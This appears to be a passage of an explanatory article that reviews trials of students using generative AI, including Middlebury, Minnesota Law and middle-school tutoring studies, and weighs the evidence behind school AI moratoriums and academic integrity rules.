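This study isn't a randomized trial, so something else may have changed how students handled word problems. But its data cover eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, far longer than nearly any experiment, and the students were doing their normal work. It also covers the situation that worries schools most, in which a student works at home unsupervised and can finish early.

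### Undergraduates with and without permission to use AI

Contractor and Reyes came closest to testing a rule on AI use. In spring 2025, they recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont and randomly assigned them to rooms where they could or could not use generative AI.

Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Both groups could read and search online. Students with permission to use ChatGPT also had an account open in the browser, and about 70% of them used it. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI. The researchers hadn't told them about either in advance, and almost nobody had looked anything up in between.

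The students with permission did better throughout:

- On the first test they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%.
- A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead of the other group's 50.0%.
- Graders who didn't know which group a student was in also tended to prefer their second essays, which they had written without help.

These results contradict the simplest version of the claim behind the new rules, because banning AI during an assignment left students knowing slightly less, at least in these conditions.

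The later differences are less certain than the first. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the 3.9 points about 7% of the time. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but nobody did a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break them, and excluding everyone who admitted doing so cuts the AI group's advantage on that test by nearly half.

The researchers also read the students' ChatGPT conversations and grouped the users by what they asked for. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI.

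| How students used ChatGPT | Share of users | First essay, with AI available | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain and advise | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| For both purposes | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| To do the work | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit from it a week later. A professor who graded only the first essay would have given the highest marks to the students who probably learned least.

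This evidence is much weaker than the main comparison because students chose how to use ChatGPT. Those who handed over the whole essay may have cared less about the topic. There were also only roughly seven of them (the bottom row), if about half of the 211 students had permission.

But other experiments support the pattern. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners toward explanations or their own effort and let others use the same AI more freely. Scores without AI help rose in four of the six, including the Turkish trial.

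### How time affects the results

AI helped the Middlebury students and hurt the Brazilian ones, perhaps in large part because of how long they worked. Most Middlebury students used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI worked about as long on average as those without. Students with AI used the time they saved on writing to read and search. The Brazilian students could stop when they finished the presentation, and the ALEKS users could move on to the next problem.

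Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary school students that fits this explanation. AI use was associated with lower exam scores mainly among students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as their classmates scored the same as those who didn't use it.

If time spent working explains these results, New York and Los Angeles have restricted AI in classrooms, where it's easiest to use well. A teacher can keep a class working for the whole period and see who is pasting in answers. At home, where the moratoriums don't apply, a student can use the same chatbot to finish in five minutes. The districts had other reasons for the restrictions, including privacy and screen time, but their policies do little about this use at home, which has the worst evidence against it.

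### A trial with law students

In fall 2025, four University of Minnesota professors ran the trial most relevant to law schools. They divided about 100 second- and third-year students into two groups, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Co-author Daniel Schwarcz explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the professors expected early help from AI to leave students worse off once they lost it. They registered that prediction in advance.

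The students took the role of junior lawyers and did four tasks in about three hours:

1. They read five sources on an obscure question of property law and wrote a memo stating the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to check its output against the sources and ask it follow-up questions. The other group worked without AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI, notes or sources.
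3. Everyone wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's problem.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise the second memo in 20 minutes.

The AI group wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, and finished them sooner. Contrary to the prediction, it also wrote better second memos, when neither group had AI.

Critics suspected that the students without AI hadn't had enough time to read. In Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), one of the researchers replied that the sources totaled 12 pages and that these students used about 69 of the 75 minutes available. He took this as a sign that the limit was reasonable, but it could also mean that many of them were still working when time ran short. The researchers don't know how the students divided their time between reading and writing.

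It seems more important that students in the third task could consult their first memo while they wrote the second, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. The AI group no longer had Gemini, but they still had a better memo that Gemini had helped them write. Schwarcz says the AI group's advantage disappears once the researchers account for the quality of the first memo, and concludes that AI had helped students understand the rule. The same result would appear if students had simply copied the rule from their better first memos.

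The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test because students had nothing to consult. The researchers report that early AI use did not harm comprehension on these questions, though it did not improve it either. This is still good news for a school such as Columbia, which lets students use AI to summarize cases as long as they read what they cite.

The last task, in which students revised their memos with Gemini, is relevant to rules on polishing. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their writing less precise. That's plausible, but no group revised without AI for comparison. Some of the highest-scoring memos would also score lower on a second grading just because chance had raised their first scores.

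Schwarcz said in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer", but one afternoon's work on one question can't establish that. He told the American Arbitration Association that nobody has data on what years of AI use do to a lawyer's skills, and he remains wary of letting first-year students use it early. His participants had already finished their first year, which Berkeley's Hoofnagle most wants to protect and Chicago has made device-free. The trial tested AI use by students who already knew how to read a case, so it doesn't show whether new students would learn to read one with AI's help.

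*AI Cosmos (2026)*, from Tsinghua University, reports that students learned more legal reasoning from role-playing scenarios with AI than from a conventional chatbot. Both groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether either learned more than students with a casebook would have. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen contracts professors compared answers to students' questions without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's to a colleague's about 75% of the time. That makes AI a promising tutor, but the professors' preferences don't show whether students who read its answers learn to answer such questions themselves.

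### Mayor Mamdani's claim about industry research

Mayor Mamdani defended the moratorium partly by saying he knew of no study in which AI helped elementary or middle schoolers, except research sponsored by companies that would profit, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript.

Readers can use Stanford's review to check this claim. The table shows the five studies in which researchers gave middle-grade students a particular AI tool.

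| Tool | Students | Result | Who did the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Guided Learning, in half of math lessons | 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Math scores 0.26 standard deviations higher | Google and a partner organization |
| Coursemojo, for reading and writing | 2,045 sixth graders, US | Higher scores on Tennessee's state test | LXD Research |
| Coursemojo, for reading and writing | 2,771 sixth graders, US | Higher scores on Texas's state test, no difference on another test | LXD Research |
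| AI tutor in math practice software | 6,997 in grades 6–8, US | No overall gain in later learning | Academic researchers |
| ChatGPT with extra study prompts | 241 in grades 7–9, Germany | No gain over ordinary ChatGPT | Academic researchers |

Google's trial of Guided Learning is the only randomized trial here that found a clear gain. Students worked in pairs toward goals their teachers had set and then discussed the work as a class, so the trial provides little evidence about how the software affects a child who uses it alone.

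The Coursemojo studies may contradict him, but that depends on who paid for them, and the review doesn't include their funding sources. They weren't randomized either, and schools that adopt a new reading program may differ from those that don't.

The large American trial is the best independent evidence for these grades. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some students an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations while they practiced math. Separately, they required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and it didn't improve their learning overall. Among students with the three-in-a-row requirement, the tutor helped on one kind of problem they had practiced, but not on the broader measure.

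The mayor's claim therefore holds up fairly well for AI that middle schoolers use themselves. For elementary schools, it is true mainly because almost nobody has done the research, sponsored or not. A lack of proven benefits can justify waiting, but it isn't evidence that AI harms young children. The large American trial also didn't find that AI left students knowing less.

His wording is too broad if it includes AI that adults use. In one trial, 900 tutors worked with 1,800 students from low-income US schools, and some tutors got live suggestions from an AI tool. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master a lesson. New York still lets teachers use AI, so this result isn't evidence against the moratorium.

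Teachers' use of AI can also harm students. When researchers in Türkiye gave teachers of grades 5 through 12 a chatbot for teaching tasks for a semester, their students became less motivated, and scores fell in the classes of weaker teachers. Most of the teachers used the chatbot to write materials that they barely changed. The city's policy treats teachers' use of AI as much safer than students' use, but this experiment suggests that its safety depends on how teachers use it.

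One of the review's three funders is Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The review still includes many results that wouldn't help Google sell anything, which is a reason to read a study's methods before dismissing it because of who paid.

### What the trials leave open

Most trials last between an hour and a semester. They can show that a student remembers less about carbon capture a week later, but the law schools and parents worry that years of relying on AI will leave students unable to build an argument. No experiment has run long enough to test that. The ALEKS data come closest, but they cover only mathematics problems.

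The Turkish students used GPT-4, the Middlebury students GPT-4o and the Minnesota students Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Better models give better explanations, which should help students who want to learn. They can also complete more of an assignment with less effort from students, which should do more harm to the rest. The older trials can't show which effect is larger.

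Hardly any research tests academic integrity rules themselves. The Middlebury experiment compared allowing AI with banning it, but two proctors in each room enforced the ban, and students had put their phones away. It shows what happens when students obey a ban, but a professor who bans AI on a take-home paper cannot be sure they will.

A few trials resemble what schools ask of students. Contractor and Reyes describe two in which researchers gave learners written guidance on using AI well, much as a syllabus might. In one, later test scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better on the exam. Written guidance alone can therefore sometimes change students' behavior, but that doesn't guarantee that they learn more. Another trial, with 97 graduate students, required some of them to attempt a task before they could get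 help from AI. The requirement made no significant difference to what they learned.

None of these trials tested a disclosure requirement, a traffic-light label or a default ban like Berkeley's. A university could test such rules at little expense, since many large courses already have several sections. It could randomly assign each section a different AI rule for one semester, give everyone the same supervised exam, and ask students anonymously whether they had followed the rule.
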